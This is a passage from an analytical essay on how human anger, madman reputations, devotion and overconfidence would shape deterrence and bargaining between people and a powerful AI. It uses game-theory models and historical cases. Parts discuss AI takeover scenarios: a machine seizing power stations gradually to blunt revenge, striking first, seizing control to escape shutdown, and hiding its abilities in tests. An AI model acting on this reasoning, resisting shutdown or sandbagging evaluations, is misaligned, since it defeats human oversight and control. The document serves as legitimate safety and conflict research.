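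Many second players carried out their threats. When a first player grabbed anyway, those who had sent a threat punished 43% of the time, against 18% for those who had sent a different message. People may threaten when they already intend to punish, so this doesn't prove that making a threat causes them to carry it out. Dufwenberg and colleagues partly address this by comparing each person's behaviour across rounds, and still find that the odds of punishing were more than three times as high after a threat. Letting second players send messages raised their earnings and lowered the first players', and combined earnings rose by $1.05.

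The researchers explain these results with a model in which anger comes from disappointed expectations. A player's frustration, F, is the amount they expected to earn minus the most they can still get, or zero if that is negative. The player then acts as if maximising

own money − θ × F × the other player's money

where θ measures how strongly frustration makes that player want to hurt the other. In the $3 version, someone who expected the first player to share was counting on $13. After a grab they can get at most $3, so F is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, while punishing is worth 0. The player punishes if θ is above about 0.018.

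If the same player had expected the grab, F would be zero, and they would take the $3 however large θ was. Making a threat can therefore make it credible, because someone who has made one expects the other player to back down. A grab then comes as a nasty surprise and produces the anger needed to punish it.

Negotiation experiments offer similar evidence, though they concern the display of emotion more than its cause. McManus cites a 2013 study by the psychologist Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues in which emotional inconsistency won concessions from the other negotiator. She also cites research on when expressing anger helps a negotiator and when it hurts. A volatile negotiator resembles Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer, since the other side can't be sure that any refusal is safe. But negotiators can often avoid trouble by conceding something minor, so these results are weak evidence that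 a machine would give up something it badly wants.

The players in these experiments were human, and in the grabbing game and the ultimatum game they had no way to remove the other player's power to punish. The results are therefore better evidence that people will pay for revenge than that the threat of it would deter a machine.

### Ways around a known temper

If anger depends on surprise, a machine could avoid much of it by lowering people's expectations. In the $3 version, a player who thinks a grab is 80% likely and plans to accept it expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = $5 on average. A grab then produces a frustration of only 2, compared with 10 for a player who was sure the other would not grab. A machine that let people get used to the idea of losing the power station might face much less revenge than one that took it suddenly.

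Taking things in small steps would have a similar effect. Each loss would cause a little frustration, perhaps never enough to outweigh what people would lose by fighting back. Schelling advises anyone making a threat to tie it to a clearly defined, visible act, because an opponent will exploit any room for interpretation. Anger rarely has such a clear trigger. People may not know which step will enrage them, so the machine can't be sure where to stop. That uncertainty might make it cautious, or it might go too far by mistake.

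Fixed arrangements can make a threat more credible than anger does. A government could announce in advance that it will cut the machine's power if it enters a particular building, and give the job to officials who have no authority to make exceptions. Like anger, this stops people from talking themselves out of retaliating, but the trigger is clearer and doesn't depend on anyone's mood. The machine could still get around the threat if it were able to bribe the officials or disable the switch.

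Deterrence also depends on how many people can retaliate. Suppose that 30 officials could each wreck the machine's equipment, and that each independently has a 5% chance of doing so if it seizes the power station. The chance that at least one retaliates is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, which is enough to deter a machine that cannot disarm them, even if most of the population would forgive the seizure. But if each official also has a 1% chance of attacking the machine when it has done nothing, the chance of an unprovoked attack is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Seizing the power station then raises the danger by only 53 percentage points, less than the 67 needed to deter the machine, so it does better to seize it. Giving more people the means to retaliate can therefore weaken deterrence if some of them might attack without provocation.

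Finally, the machine can also make commitments. Schelling points out that someone who expects a threat can forestall it by acting first, by cutting off communication, or by visibly committing to go ahead whatever happens. If the machine or its designers fixed its behaviour so that it never gave in to threats, people would gain nothing by making them. A purely calculating person would then see that retaliation only adds to the damage on both sides, but an angry person might retaliate anyway. If each side commits itself before learning that the other has done the same, the machine seizes the power station, the people wreck its equipment, and both end up worse off than if either had been able to back down.

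## What happens to leaders and fighters who seem irrational

National leaders have tried to gain an advantage by seeming irrational, even when millions of lives were at stake. Richard Nixon wanted to end the Vietnam War on good terms, and he told his chief of staff that the North Vietnamese should believe he "might do anything to stop the war". His aides would spread the word that nobody could restrain him when he was angry and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon called this the madman theory, which became the best-known name for the method. He predicted that North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be begging for peace within two days.

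In October 1969 Nixon tried to seem irrational to the Soviet Union, hoping it would put pressure on North Vietnam. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *The Madman Myth*, write that he sent 18 bombers with nuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, with orders to turn back just short of it and circle near the border for several days. He also told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to inform the Soviet ambassador that the president was out of control. The ambassador reported to Moscow that Nixon was growing emotional and unbalanced about Vietnam, but the Soviet Union did not give way. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work*, cite evidence that Soviet leaders interpreted the alert as a warning about their border war with China. Behaviour that seems irrational can alarm an opponent without making clear what the opponent could do to stop it.

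### Four kinds of apparent madness

McManus argues that people use "mad" for leaders who behave in different ways. Some have extreme preferences, such as barely minding a war that kills hundreds of thousands, while others disregard consequences, at least some of the time. She also distinguishes leaders who seem mad only about a particular issue, or only when provoked, from those who seem mad about everything. She is interested in what opponents believe about a leader, whether or not they are right.

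The table shows her predictions, with the case she uses to illustrate each one.

| | Extreme preferences | Disregard for consequences |
|---|---|---|
| About one issue, or when provoked | Helpful (Hitler, 1938) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev, 1958–59) |
| About everything | Harmful (Saddam Hussein, 2001–03) | Harmful (Gaddafi, 1980s) |

McManus expects extreme preferences about a single issue to help most, because they make a threat close to certain. Suppose an opponent would lose 10 by giving in to a demand and 30 in a war. If the leader making the demand will definitely fight over it, the opponent loses 20 less by giving in. A hot-tempered leader who would fight only a quarter of the time is less persuasive, because the opponent then loses less by refusing (7.5 on average) than by giving in.

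The opponent also has to believe that giving in will bring peace. A leader who cares only about one province will presumably stop after getting it, but one who wants everything will make another demand. If the first concession strengthens that leader enough to raise the opponent's war losses from 30 to 40, giving in once and fighting later means losing 50 altogether, so it would be better to fight at once. Political scientists call this an assurance problem. Seitz and Talmadge illustrate it with a police officer who tells a suspect to stop but adds that she may shoot anyway, which gives the suspect little reason to obey.

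Hitler seemed determined to get what he wanted, but also limited in his aims. In 1938 he demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called him half mad and was certain that a refusal would mean war. But Hitler told Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe, and British officials believed him or at least hoped it was true. Britain and France gave way, and within six months Germany occupied most of the rest of the Czech lands.

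Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had a reputation for drinking and losing his temper. In November 1958 he threatened to end Western military access to West Berlin within six months. The British feared he would react wildly and emotionally if they stood firm, and wanted to make concessions. President Eisenhower cared more about Berlin and was willing to run the risk. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum the following September.

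British intelligence analysts considered Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, a rational calculator with a taste for risk and a boundless desire for power. Bill Clinton's administration thought outside pressure could contain him, and did not invade. Officials under George W. Bush concluded that they would have to fight him sooner or later, and the United States invaded even though Saddam had let weapons inspectors back into the country in late 2002.

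American officials thought Muammar Gaddafi of Libya might lash out at any time, with or without a reason. In 1986 Ronald Reagan's government bombed targets in Libya, including the barracks where Gaddafi lived. McManus thinks the government probably hoped to kill him, because nobody expected concessions to change his behaviour.

McManus acknowledges that four cases can only illustrate a theory. Hitler and Khrushchev led great powers, while Saddam and Gaddafi ruled countries far weaker than the United States, so power may explain much of the difference. Still, the cases suggest that people would do best against a machine that expected them to fight to the end over one clearly defined matter, such as control of nuclear weapons, but otherwise to leave it alone. If it expected them to attack no matter what it did, it would have the same reason to remove them that the Bush administration saw for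 removing Saddam.

### Reputations for madness in the data

McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested the madman theory on a much larger set of leaders. She used news reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness and looked at how often other countries started military disputes, ranging from threats of force to war, with that leader's country. Each of the 62,384 observations covers one country's opportunity to start a dispute with another in a particular year. The potential target's leader had a slight reputation for madness in about 12% of observations and a strong reputation in only 0.5%.

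Leaders who seemed mad were more likely to become targets than leaders who did not. The chance of a dispute in an average observation was 0.7%. For a leader who would otherwise face that risk, McManus's estimate implies a risk of about 6% with a strong reputation for madness. Leaders with a slight reputation were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as leaders with none. In both groups, the added risk was greater when the leader's country was weak compared with the potential attacker.

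A second dataset covers 759 disputes that had already begun and records whether the target responded with military action or threats of its own. On average, 42% of targets did. The estimate implies that about 59% would if the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation for madness made such a response less likely, but only if the leader's country had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities. McManus published these corrected results after finding an error in her figures for military power.

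People facing a powerful machine would be the weaker side, so both results are relevant to them. A slight reputation for madness might help them once a dispute had started, but it would also make the machine more likely to start one.

One weakness of the data is that leaders may get a reputation for madness because they are already in dangerous quarrels. McManus reduces this problem by measuring reputations a year earlier and allowing for recent disputes, but can't remove it completely. Strong reputations are also so rare that a few people have a large effect on the results. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influence the deterrence estimates. Campbell-Seremetis (2020), in *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, adds that a measure based on the press can't distinguish journalists' language from what decision-makers believe. He nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion,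 that leaders who seem irrational attract more threats and force and get worse results from negotiations.

Later research gives the theory slightly more support. In five survey experiments, seeming mad gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but reduced their support at home. Research from 2024 links strong reputations for madness to the signing of nonaggression pacts, in which countries promise not to attack each other. The link is weaker for countries that are far from the leader or have more allies. Neighbours may therefore negotiate with a leader who frightens them, though their aim is a promise of peace.

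### Nuclear threats and the fear of accidents

Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that seeming mad helps leaders with nuclear weapons coerce other countries, even though a small chance that such a leader will lose control is terrifying. They compared more than 200 attempts at military coercion between 1918 and 2001 and found that countries with nuclear weapons succeeded slightly less often than countries without them. *Brinkmanship Busts* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) examines nine cases in which leaders, including Khrushchev and Nixon, openly brandished nuclear weapons and did not get what they wanted.

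Sechser and Fuhrmann also studied how leaders behaved in 19 crises that involved nuclear threats. Hardly any of these leaders worried about stumbling into a war by accident. They attribute this to the illusion of control, a bias that makes people overestimate their power over events. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane against Moscow's instructions, and American radar stations reported missile launches that had not happened. Khrushchev was unusual in worrying about losing control, and he warned Kennedy that it might happen to them both.

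This evidence may not apply to a machine. If human leaders ignored the danger because they were overconfident, a machine that estimated it more accurately might be more likely to back down. The madman theory's poor record would then be partly due to the irrationality of the people being threatened.

On the other hand, a machine might be harder to fool. Seitz and Talmadge point out that leaders must consistently disregard consequences before anyone will believe they are mad. Donald Trump raised tariffs sharply in 2025 but retreated from the most extreme ones after markets fell, and some people on Wall Street began to say that he "always chickens out". The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) argues that Trump openly and regularly uses a tactic that Nixon used selectively and in secret. A machine could compare a leader's wild statements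 with years of cautious decisions and conclude that the madness was an act. It would be more likely to believe people who really don't care about the consequences, because their past behaviour would support their threats.

### Fighters who won't give up

The anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues call some of these people devoted actors. Devoted actors feel inseparable from a group with which they share a sacred value, meaning a religious or secular value that they refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. In the terms used earlier, they have extreme preferences.

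*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) reports interviews with 56 men who had been fighting the Islamic State (ISIS) in northern Iraq. They belonged to the Kurdish Peshmerga, the Iraqi army and a Sunni Arab militia, and more than half had been wounded in battle. They had recently fought for the village of Kudilah, where about 90 ISIS fighters faced several hundred opponents. More than half of the ISIS fighters died, including over a dozen suicide attackers.

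The researchers asked each man to choose between the values he held sacred, such as an independent Kurdistan, and the groups he felt closest to. 86% of the men put at least one value ahead of a group, and 59% put one ahead of their own family. Those who did so also said they would make greater sacrifices for the value. The researchers gave 545 people in Spain a similar choice, and the paper reports that more than 77% chose the group, which for most of them was their family. Those who chose the value were again more willing to make sacrifices.

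The fighters also rated the strength of various armed forces. They rated the United States high in physical strength (troops and weapons) but low in what they called spiritual strength (conviction and courage), and they rated ISIS the other way round. Fighters who saw more spiritual strength tended to be more willing to make sacrifices, but the correlation was only 0.32, so the ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in willingness.

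Most of this evidence is what people said they would do. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* notes that some researchers identify a sacred value from a single question about whether a person would give it up for material benefits. Saying no to a researcher is easy, but the fighters were risking their lives, so their answers deserve more weight. Wounded fighters also expressed more willingness to make sacrifices than the others, but it is unclear whether their devotion had led them into danger or the fighting had made them more devoted.

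Another result from Spain suggests that devotion can frighten opponents. In two online experiments with a total of 964 people, those who saw ISIS as spiritually strong were the least willing to make sacrifices for democracy or support armed action by their country. People who thought ISIS had the stronger convictions of the two sides also expressed more fear and panic. Causing such fear would be an advantage against human soldiers and voters, but a machine has no morale to lose unless its designers gave it something similar. Otherwise, it would respond only to the damage it expected devoted people to do.

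### Why weaker sides sometimes win

Gómez and Atran say that since the Second World War insurgents have generally prevailed against states, in some cases with a tenth of the troops and firepower. *For Cause and Comrade* (Atran, Sheikh and Gómez, 2014) suggests that devotion may be the reason. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes how this could work. An attacker usually plans to use as much force as possible at the start. If the defenders survive, they can gather more people and resources, while the attacker has already committed nearly everything it can or will. Atran's examples include Napoleon's and Hitler's invasions of Russia and the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

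A simple calculation shows when a stronger side should stop. Suppose that victory is worth V, each further year of fighting costs c, and the chance of winning in any one year is p. Fighting on is worthwhile only if

p > c / V

If an occupying power values a country at 100 and loses 10 a year by fighting for it, staying is worthwhile only if its chance of victory is above 10%. Defenders who reduce that chance to 5% give the occupier good reason to leave, even if they can't defeat its army. Raising its yearly losses enough has the same effect.

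A machine might value victory much more. If control of the world's power stations were worth 1,000 to it, a 1% chance of winning each year would justify the same cost, so fighting would still be worthwhile after the defenders had cut its chance to 5%. Its costs might also be lower. Voters grow tired of a war that kills their relatives, while a machine could replace lost equipment as long as it had factories and power. Human resistance has often succeeded by outlasting an opponent's patience, which might not work against a machine.

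A machine might stop fighting over a small prize sooner than people would. Governments sometimes keep fighting to avoid humiliation or to justify earlier losses, but a machine that weighed only future losses against future gains would ignore both. Devoted defenders could therefore be very effective against a machine that was trying to take one mine and could find the same metal elsewhere.

Occupiers have usually also wanted something from the population, such as obedience or a friendly government, which gives even poorly armed people a way to frustrate them. A machine that needed only land or electricity could keep people away from those resources and ignore their loyalties.

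Determined fighters also need supplies. Atran quotes the reply of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, when the United States offered to evacuate him in 2022: "I need ammunition, not a ride." Britain and the Soviet Union kept fighting in the Second World War when defeat seemed likely, but America also sent its allies more than $50 billion in supplies, most of it to those two countries. The fighters at Thermopylae, Masada and the Alamo were determined too, and nearly all of them died. If people everywhere were fighting a machine at once, they would have no outside ally to supply them.

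A machine could misjudge how hard people would fight, as American officials have done repeatedly. They overestimated the Iraqi army in 2014 and the Afghan army in 2021, and underestimated Ukraine in 2022. Atran thinks researchers can measure the will to fight, and if so, a machine could too. An underestimate might encourage the machine to attack, so it would not necessarily protect people, though the attack could require many more resources than planned.

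People may not need sacred values to keep fighting. According to Atran, Hitler offered Britain fairly generous terms but promised the Soviets only enslavement or annihilation. Someone with ordinary preferences has good reason to resist if surrender means death. A machine that threatened everyone would give everyone that reason, so it might do better to offer safety to people who stayed out of its way. Many would probably accept, since even most of the Spaniards with a sacred value put their families first.

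## Whether human irrationality makes war with a machine more likely

An offer of safety to people who stay out of the way is a simple peace deal. A machine that expected to win a war might still prefer a deal, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon modelled why governments ever fight when a settlement would spare them the losses. His model can also show which kinds of irrationality would lead to war with a machine and which would only change the terms of peace.

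### The bargaining range

Suppose that people and a machine want the same pot of resources, worth 1. If they fight, war destroys a share d of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If the machine wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to the machine and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. Neither side will accept less than it expects to get by fighting, so a deal that gives people a share x is better for both if

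(1 − p)(1 − d) < x < 1 − p(1 − d)

The shares that meet this condition form the bargaining range. Its width is always d, because a deal saves what war would destroy.

If war destroys 20% of the pot and the machine wins 70% of the time, war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot to the machine and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to people. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives people between 0.24 and 0.44 of the pot to war.

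To show that such a range exists, Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the pot as finely as they wish. But some prizes seem to be all or nothing. If the pot were a single data centre that only one side could control, no division of it would fall between 0.24 and 0.44. A lottery that gave people a 30% chance of keeping it would still give them the same odds as a war, without the destruction. Mafia bosses have reportedly shared out construction contracts by lottery for this reason. A lottery only works if the loser honours the draw, however, and Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really problems of commitment. People might also refuse to gamble with the data centre if they held it sacred.

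In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He argues that humans and these systems would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win and to distrust each other's promises. He assumes that both sides are mostly rational and still finds a significant risk of war. He calls this a worst-case analysis because war may come even if both sides play their best strategies. Less rational people wouldn't necessarily make war more likely, since some mistakes make a deal easier to reach.

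### Overconfidence

People's true chance of winning in the example is 30%. If they believe it is h, they value war at 0.8h. The machine will give them at most 0.44, so no deal is possible if h is above 0.55.

Goldstein expects overconfidence of this kind. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever become full agents, and might keep treating them as docile tools after they had become agents. Such people would in effect put their chance of winning at 100% and reject any share below 0.8. Even careful analysts might disagree widely about the odds, because nobody has ever fought a war against AI, some human weapons might not work on machines, and a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a probability of victory.

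Governments have made similar mistakes about each other. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Russia made no serious concessions, and Japan attacked and won. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement to Japan's secrecy about how good its army was. He argues that fully rational opponents can disagree about the odds only if one knows something the other doesn't. Sharing that information would resolve the disagreement, if they dared to do it. Sharing it might not help with people who believe in victory out of national pride, because they could see all the evidence and still misjudge it.

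Mild overconfidence can get people better terms. If they believe they have a 50% chance of winning, they will hold out for at least 0.40, and a machine that knows this will do better to concede that much than to fight. Excessive pessimism makes peace easier to reach but could leave people with much less than they could have had, because those who put their chance at 10% would accept as little as 0.08.

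### Defiance and scorched earth

The bargaining range can also disappear if people value fighting for its own sake. Suppose resisting is worth 0.1 to them whether or not they win. War is then worth 0.34 to them instead of 0.24. Peace is still possible, and the worst deal they might have to accept is better by 0.1. But if resisting is worth more than 0.2 to them, they will refuse even 0.44, the most the machine would give. Their preferences are extreme, but choosing war may be rational given those preferences.

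Goldstein gives several reasons people might want to fight AI. They might enjoy seeing an outsider suffer. Ethnic groups that have lived together peacefully sometimes turn violent when they begin to feel threatened, and rapid progress in AI could cause similar fear. Leaders might also blame AI for lost jobs and start a conflict as a distraction. Some scholars think Argentina's government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to distract from problems at home.

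People's willingness to destroy their own resources raises the maximum that the machine will offer, whereas a love of fighting raises the minimum that people will accept. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a side facing defeat can wreck its resources to keep them from the enemy, as retreating armies have burned their crops. Suppose that people would destroy another 0.2 of the pot if they were losing. War would then be worth only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the machine, which would give up as much as 0.58 to avoid it.

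| What people believe or want | Least they will accept | Most the machine will give | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judge their chance correctly, at 30% | 0.24 | 0.44 | Yes |
| They put their chance at 10% | 0.08 | 0.44 | Yes |
| They put their chance at 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 | Yes |
| They put their chance at 60% | 0.48 | 0.44 | No |
| They value defiance at 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | Yes |
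| They value defiance at 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.44 | No |
| They would destroy another 0.2 if losing | 0.24 | 0.58 | Yes |

The last row depends on the machine believing that people would go through with it, as with the threats of revenge discussed earlier.

### Offers to people who are hard to read

Even when a deal exists, the machine may not know how much it has to offer. Suppose that it can make one final offer, and that people are either calm, with a minimum of 0.24, or defiant, with a minimum of 0.34. If it offers 0.34, everyone accepts and it keeps 0.66. If it offers 0.24, it keeps 0.76 when people are calm but gets a war worth 0.56 when they are defiant. With a probability k that they are defiant, the low offer is worth

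0.76(1 − k) + 0.56k = 0.76 − 0.2k

This is more than 0.66 whenever k is below 50%. A machine that estimates a 30% chance that people are defiant will therefore make the low offer and accept a 30% risk of war. If its estimate is 60%, it will make the high offer, which gives calm people better terms too.

Defiant people could try to prevent a low offer by announcing the least they would accept. But calm people would also gain by claiming to be defiant, so the machine has little reason to believe anyone. Fearon describes the same problem in July 1914, when Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect. Warnings are more convincing when backed by steps that someone bluffing would be reluctant to take, such as calling up troops, but those steps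 can themselves bring war closer.

Small differences in what each side believes can decide whether a war happens. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed heads. A model of this kind can show which dispositions raise the risk of war, but it is poor at predicting when one will start.

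### Deals with a machine that is getting stronger

The two sides may agree about everything and still fight if one of them expects to lose power. Suppose they will divide one pot now and another later, each worth 1, and that a war now would settle both and destroy a fifth of each. People would win 70% of the time now but only 10% of the time later, because the machine is improving. War now is worth 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12 to people. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first pot. Later the machine will offer them only what they could then expect from fighting, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to people, so they do better to attack now.

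Both sides would gain if the machine could bind itself to giving people 0.6 each time. People would get 1.2 in total and the machine 0.8, compared with the 0.48 it expects from war. But the machine can't credibly promise this, because once it was stronger it would gain by breaking the promise. Fearon argues that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack.

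Goldstein considers this problem especially severe with AI, whose abilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps. The same problem makes it hard to bargain over an off switch, because a machine that accepted one would lose power and be less able to resist later demands. He suggests limiting how fast AI systems improve.

Short-sighted people would be less likely to start a preventive war. If they cared only half as much about the second pot as about the first, war now would be worth 0.56 + 0.28 = 0.84 to them. The machine could keep the peace by offering them slightly more than 0.8 of the first pot, and then take 0.92 of the second. Their short-sightedness, which people often regret, would prevent the war but leave them almost powerless afterwards.

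### Striking first

A surprise attack can be tempting even if neither side is growing stronger. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because a gunslinger who has been shot can't retaliate later.

Suppose the machine wins 80% of the time if it strikes first and 60% of the time if people do. Attacking first is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the machine and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to people. A human share between 0.32 and 0.36 still keeps both from attacking. But if surprise matters more, and the machine's chances are 85% and 55%, the machine needs at least 0.68 and people need at least 0.36. Together that is 1.04, more than the whole pot, so no deal is safe from a surprise attack.

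Unpredictable people make this worse. Return to the case where the machine's chances are 80% and 60%, and suppose that people hold a share of 0.34 but have a probability r of attacking for no good reason. Waiting is then worth

0.66(1 − r) + 0.48r = 0.66 − 0.18r

to the machine. Striking first is worth 0.64, so the machine should strike if r is above about 11%. It could ask for a larger share to make up for the danger, but people who are left with less than 0.32 would do better to attack it. Even at 0.32, a chance of unprovoked attack above 20% makes striking first the better choice. The same fear may help explain why leaders with a strong reputation for madness become targets more often.

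Fearon doubts that rational governments would go to war if each wanted to attack only because it expected a surprise attack from the other. They could talk to each other instead, and he cites Powell's argument that Schelling's spiral of mutual fear doesn't arise between rational opponents. These arguments are weaker if either side doubts that the other is rational.

Salib and Goldstein show how such doubts could matter even when peace is very profitable. They argue that current law puts people and capable AI systems with conflicting goals in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI's owners may shut it down at any time, so each side has reason to disable the other permanently. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

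One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could trade a new vaccine for computing power, for example, and a court could enforce the deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack worth 5,000. Peaceful trade then becomes an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking.

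The machine's choice depends on how likely it thinks people are to attack anyway. Suppose, as a simplification, that each side decides at the start whether to attack or to trade for good, and let T be the total that each would earn from trading. If people attack with probability m, trading is worth T(1 − m) to the machine and attacking is worth 5,000(1 − m) + 1,000m. Trading is better only if

m < (T − 5,000) / (T − 4,000)

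When T is 5,100, a 10% chance that people will lash out is enough to make the machine attack, but when T is 10,000, it keeps trading unless that chance is above 83%. Large gains from trade can therefore preserve peace even when people are fairly likely to lash out, provided the machine is patient enough to wait for those gains.

Erratic use of an off switch could also provoke an attack. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers a machine that earns 1 unit in each period until people shut it down, which happens with probability s per period. The machine values each period at g times the one before. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − g(1 − s)), while seizing permanent control, which uses up C units, is worth g/(1 − g) − C. If g is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 0.1% per period, the machine would give up as much as about 8 units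 to remove the risk. At 1%, it would give up nearly 49. People who often switch machines off in a panic would therefore give this machine a much stronger motive to fight than people who rarely do.

Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if the machine would lose nothing by fighting, since people who understand this will try to shut it down first. But he assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If the machine lost nothing by the attempt itself, but succeeded only half the time and was left with nothing when it failed, then at a 1% risk of shutdown the attempt would be worth 49.5, slightly less than the 50.25 from cooperating. The model also leaves out any bargain in which people agree to use the off switch less often or only for stated reasons. Calm people could keep such a promise more easily than people who panic.

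### How long people would keep their leverage

People could avoid war and still end up with less than they had before AI existed, if they accept a poor deal because war would be worse. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out when people could avoid this loss if the machine gave no weight to their welfare.

In Mohseni's model, people have leverage if the machine needs something they supply, or if they can do it enough damage when bargaining fails. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the machine could produce without human help, and let k be the damage people could do, as a fraction of that full output. If people need a share b of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, the machine will leave them better off than that only if

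b < (1 − θ) + k

Suppose b is 0.3. A machine that could produce 80% of its output alone, and that would lose another 15% in a conflict, would give up as much as 0.35 to keep people's cooperation. Now suppose it learns to produce 95% alone and its full output grows tenfold, while the damage people can do stays the same. Their leverage falls to 0.05 + 0.015 = 0.065, far less than the 0.3 they need.

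Greater output alone doesn't reduce the machine's dependence on people, because what it can produce with them and without them may grow in the same proportion. Mohseni assumes that dependence will fall as AI takes over human jobs and robots learn to make and maintain computers. New tasks that only people can do might prevent this. The second kind of leverage shrinks as output grows because k is a fraction of the machine's output. Sabotage that destroys 10 units takes a tenth of an output of 100, but only a thousandth of an output of 10,000. This assumes that people's ability to do damage won't grow as fast as the machine's output.

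Mohseni also assumes that the machine will become a tougher bargainer and that people will lose more if bargaining fails. None of these trends is a result of the model. However, AI could make land, energy and other resources more productive, which would help people by reducing the share they need.

Anger could make people more willing to do damage, but it would not increase how much they can do. If the machine's output rose tenfold, people would need to be able to do ten times as much damage to keep the same leverage.

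People might do better to stop the machine's development while they still have bargaining power. In Mohseni's model, people halt progress when they expect the next bargain to leave them worse off than the current one. This can waste gains that both sides would have shared if the machine could have made a binding promise. People also need to know how capable the machine is. Mohseni shows that a highly capable machine does best to appear weaker in tests if it loses little by hiding its abilities and people would halt any machine they knew to be that capable. This holds whether or not the machine cares about people. People might then overestimate their chances in a war even if they reason correctly.

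### When the machine is vastly stronger

The bargaining range shrinks as war becomes less destructive. Suppose the machine wins 99% of the time and war destroys only 1% of what is at stake. War is then worth about 98% of the total to the machine and 1% to people, so the two sides could agree only on a human share between about 1% and 2%. People who valued defiance at slightly more than 1% of the total, or put their chance of victory at 3%, would refuse every deal the machine was willing to make.

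Human irrationality would therefore be more likely to cause a war in this case, but the war would matter much less to the machine. Fighting would leave it at most 0.01 worse off than the best deal it could get, so it would have little reason to study what people wanted or to make them an offer. Goldstein restricts his argument to machines of roughly human-level power for this reason, and notes that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills.

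Salib and Goldstein think a machine would have to be extremely powerful before it reached this point. Even if it did every job better than people, it might gain by leaving them the less valuable work and spending its time on something else. That would stop being true if people used energy or land that the machine could put to better use. To disregard what it could lose in a war, the machine would also need weapons that took few resources and killed people without damaging anything it wanted. The weapons would have to work so fast that people had no time to destroy their own resources out of spite.

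## How a machine can predict and plan around imperfect people

A machine that could still lose something by fighting would have to estimate the numbers in these examples, such as the chance that people will take revenge or refuse a deal. To do so, it would need a model of how people choose. The simplest model assumes that people always pick the best option, but psychologists and economists have developed several alternatives that allow for mistakes. All of these models assume that people's goals are already known, since working out what people want is a separate problem.

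### Noisy choices

In the Boltzmann-rational model, people choose better options more often, but not always. If U(a) is how much a person values option a, the probability that they choose it is

P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / [the sum of e^(βU(b)) over every available option b]

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best one. With two options worth 1 and 0, they choose the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

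The chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in value between the options, and it falls as that difference grows, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If the options are worth 5 and 0, the person picks the better one more than 99% of the time even at β = 1.

A machine can use the model to estimate the chance of revenge. In the power station example, retaliating leaves people 3 worse off. If revenge is worth 4 to them, retaliating is better than doing nothing by 1, and at β = 1 they retaliate 73% of the time, just above the two-thirds needed to deter the machine. If revenge is worth only 2, a perfect optimiser would never retaliate, but these people still do so 27% of the time. In the laboratory game where players could punish a grabber, punishment similarly became steadily rarer as its cost rose, though differences between people could also produce that pattern.

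Economists call noisy choice in games quantal response. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player makes such errors and allows for the errors of others. A pedestrian who looks both ways before crossing on a green signal is also allowing for the errors of others, because drivers sometimes miss a red light.

In this model, the better option is always the more likely choice, whatever the value of β, so noise alone can't explain a mistake that most people make. For example, it can't explain why the majority choice changed when Tversky and Kahneman described the same health programmes in terms of deaths instead of lives saved.

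### Shallow reasoning and distorted values

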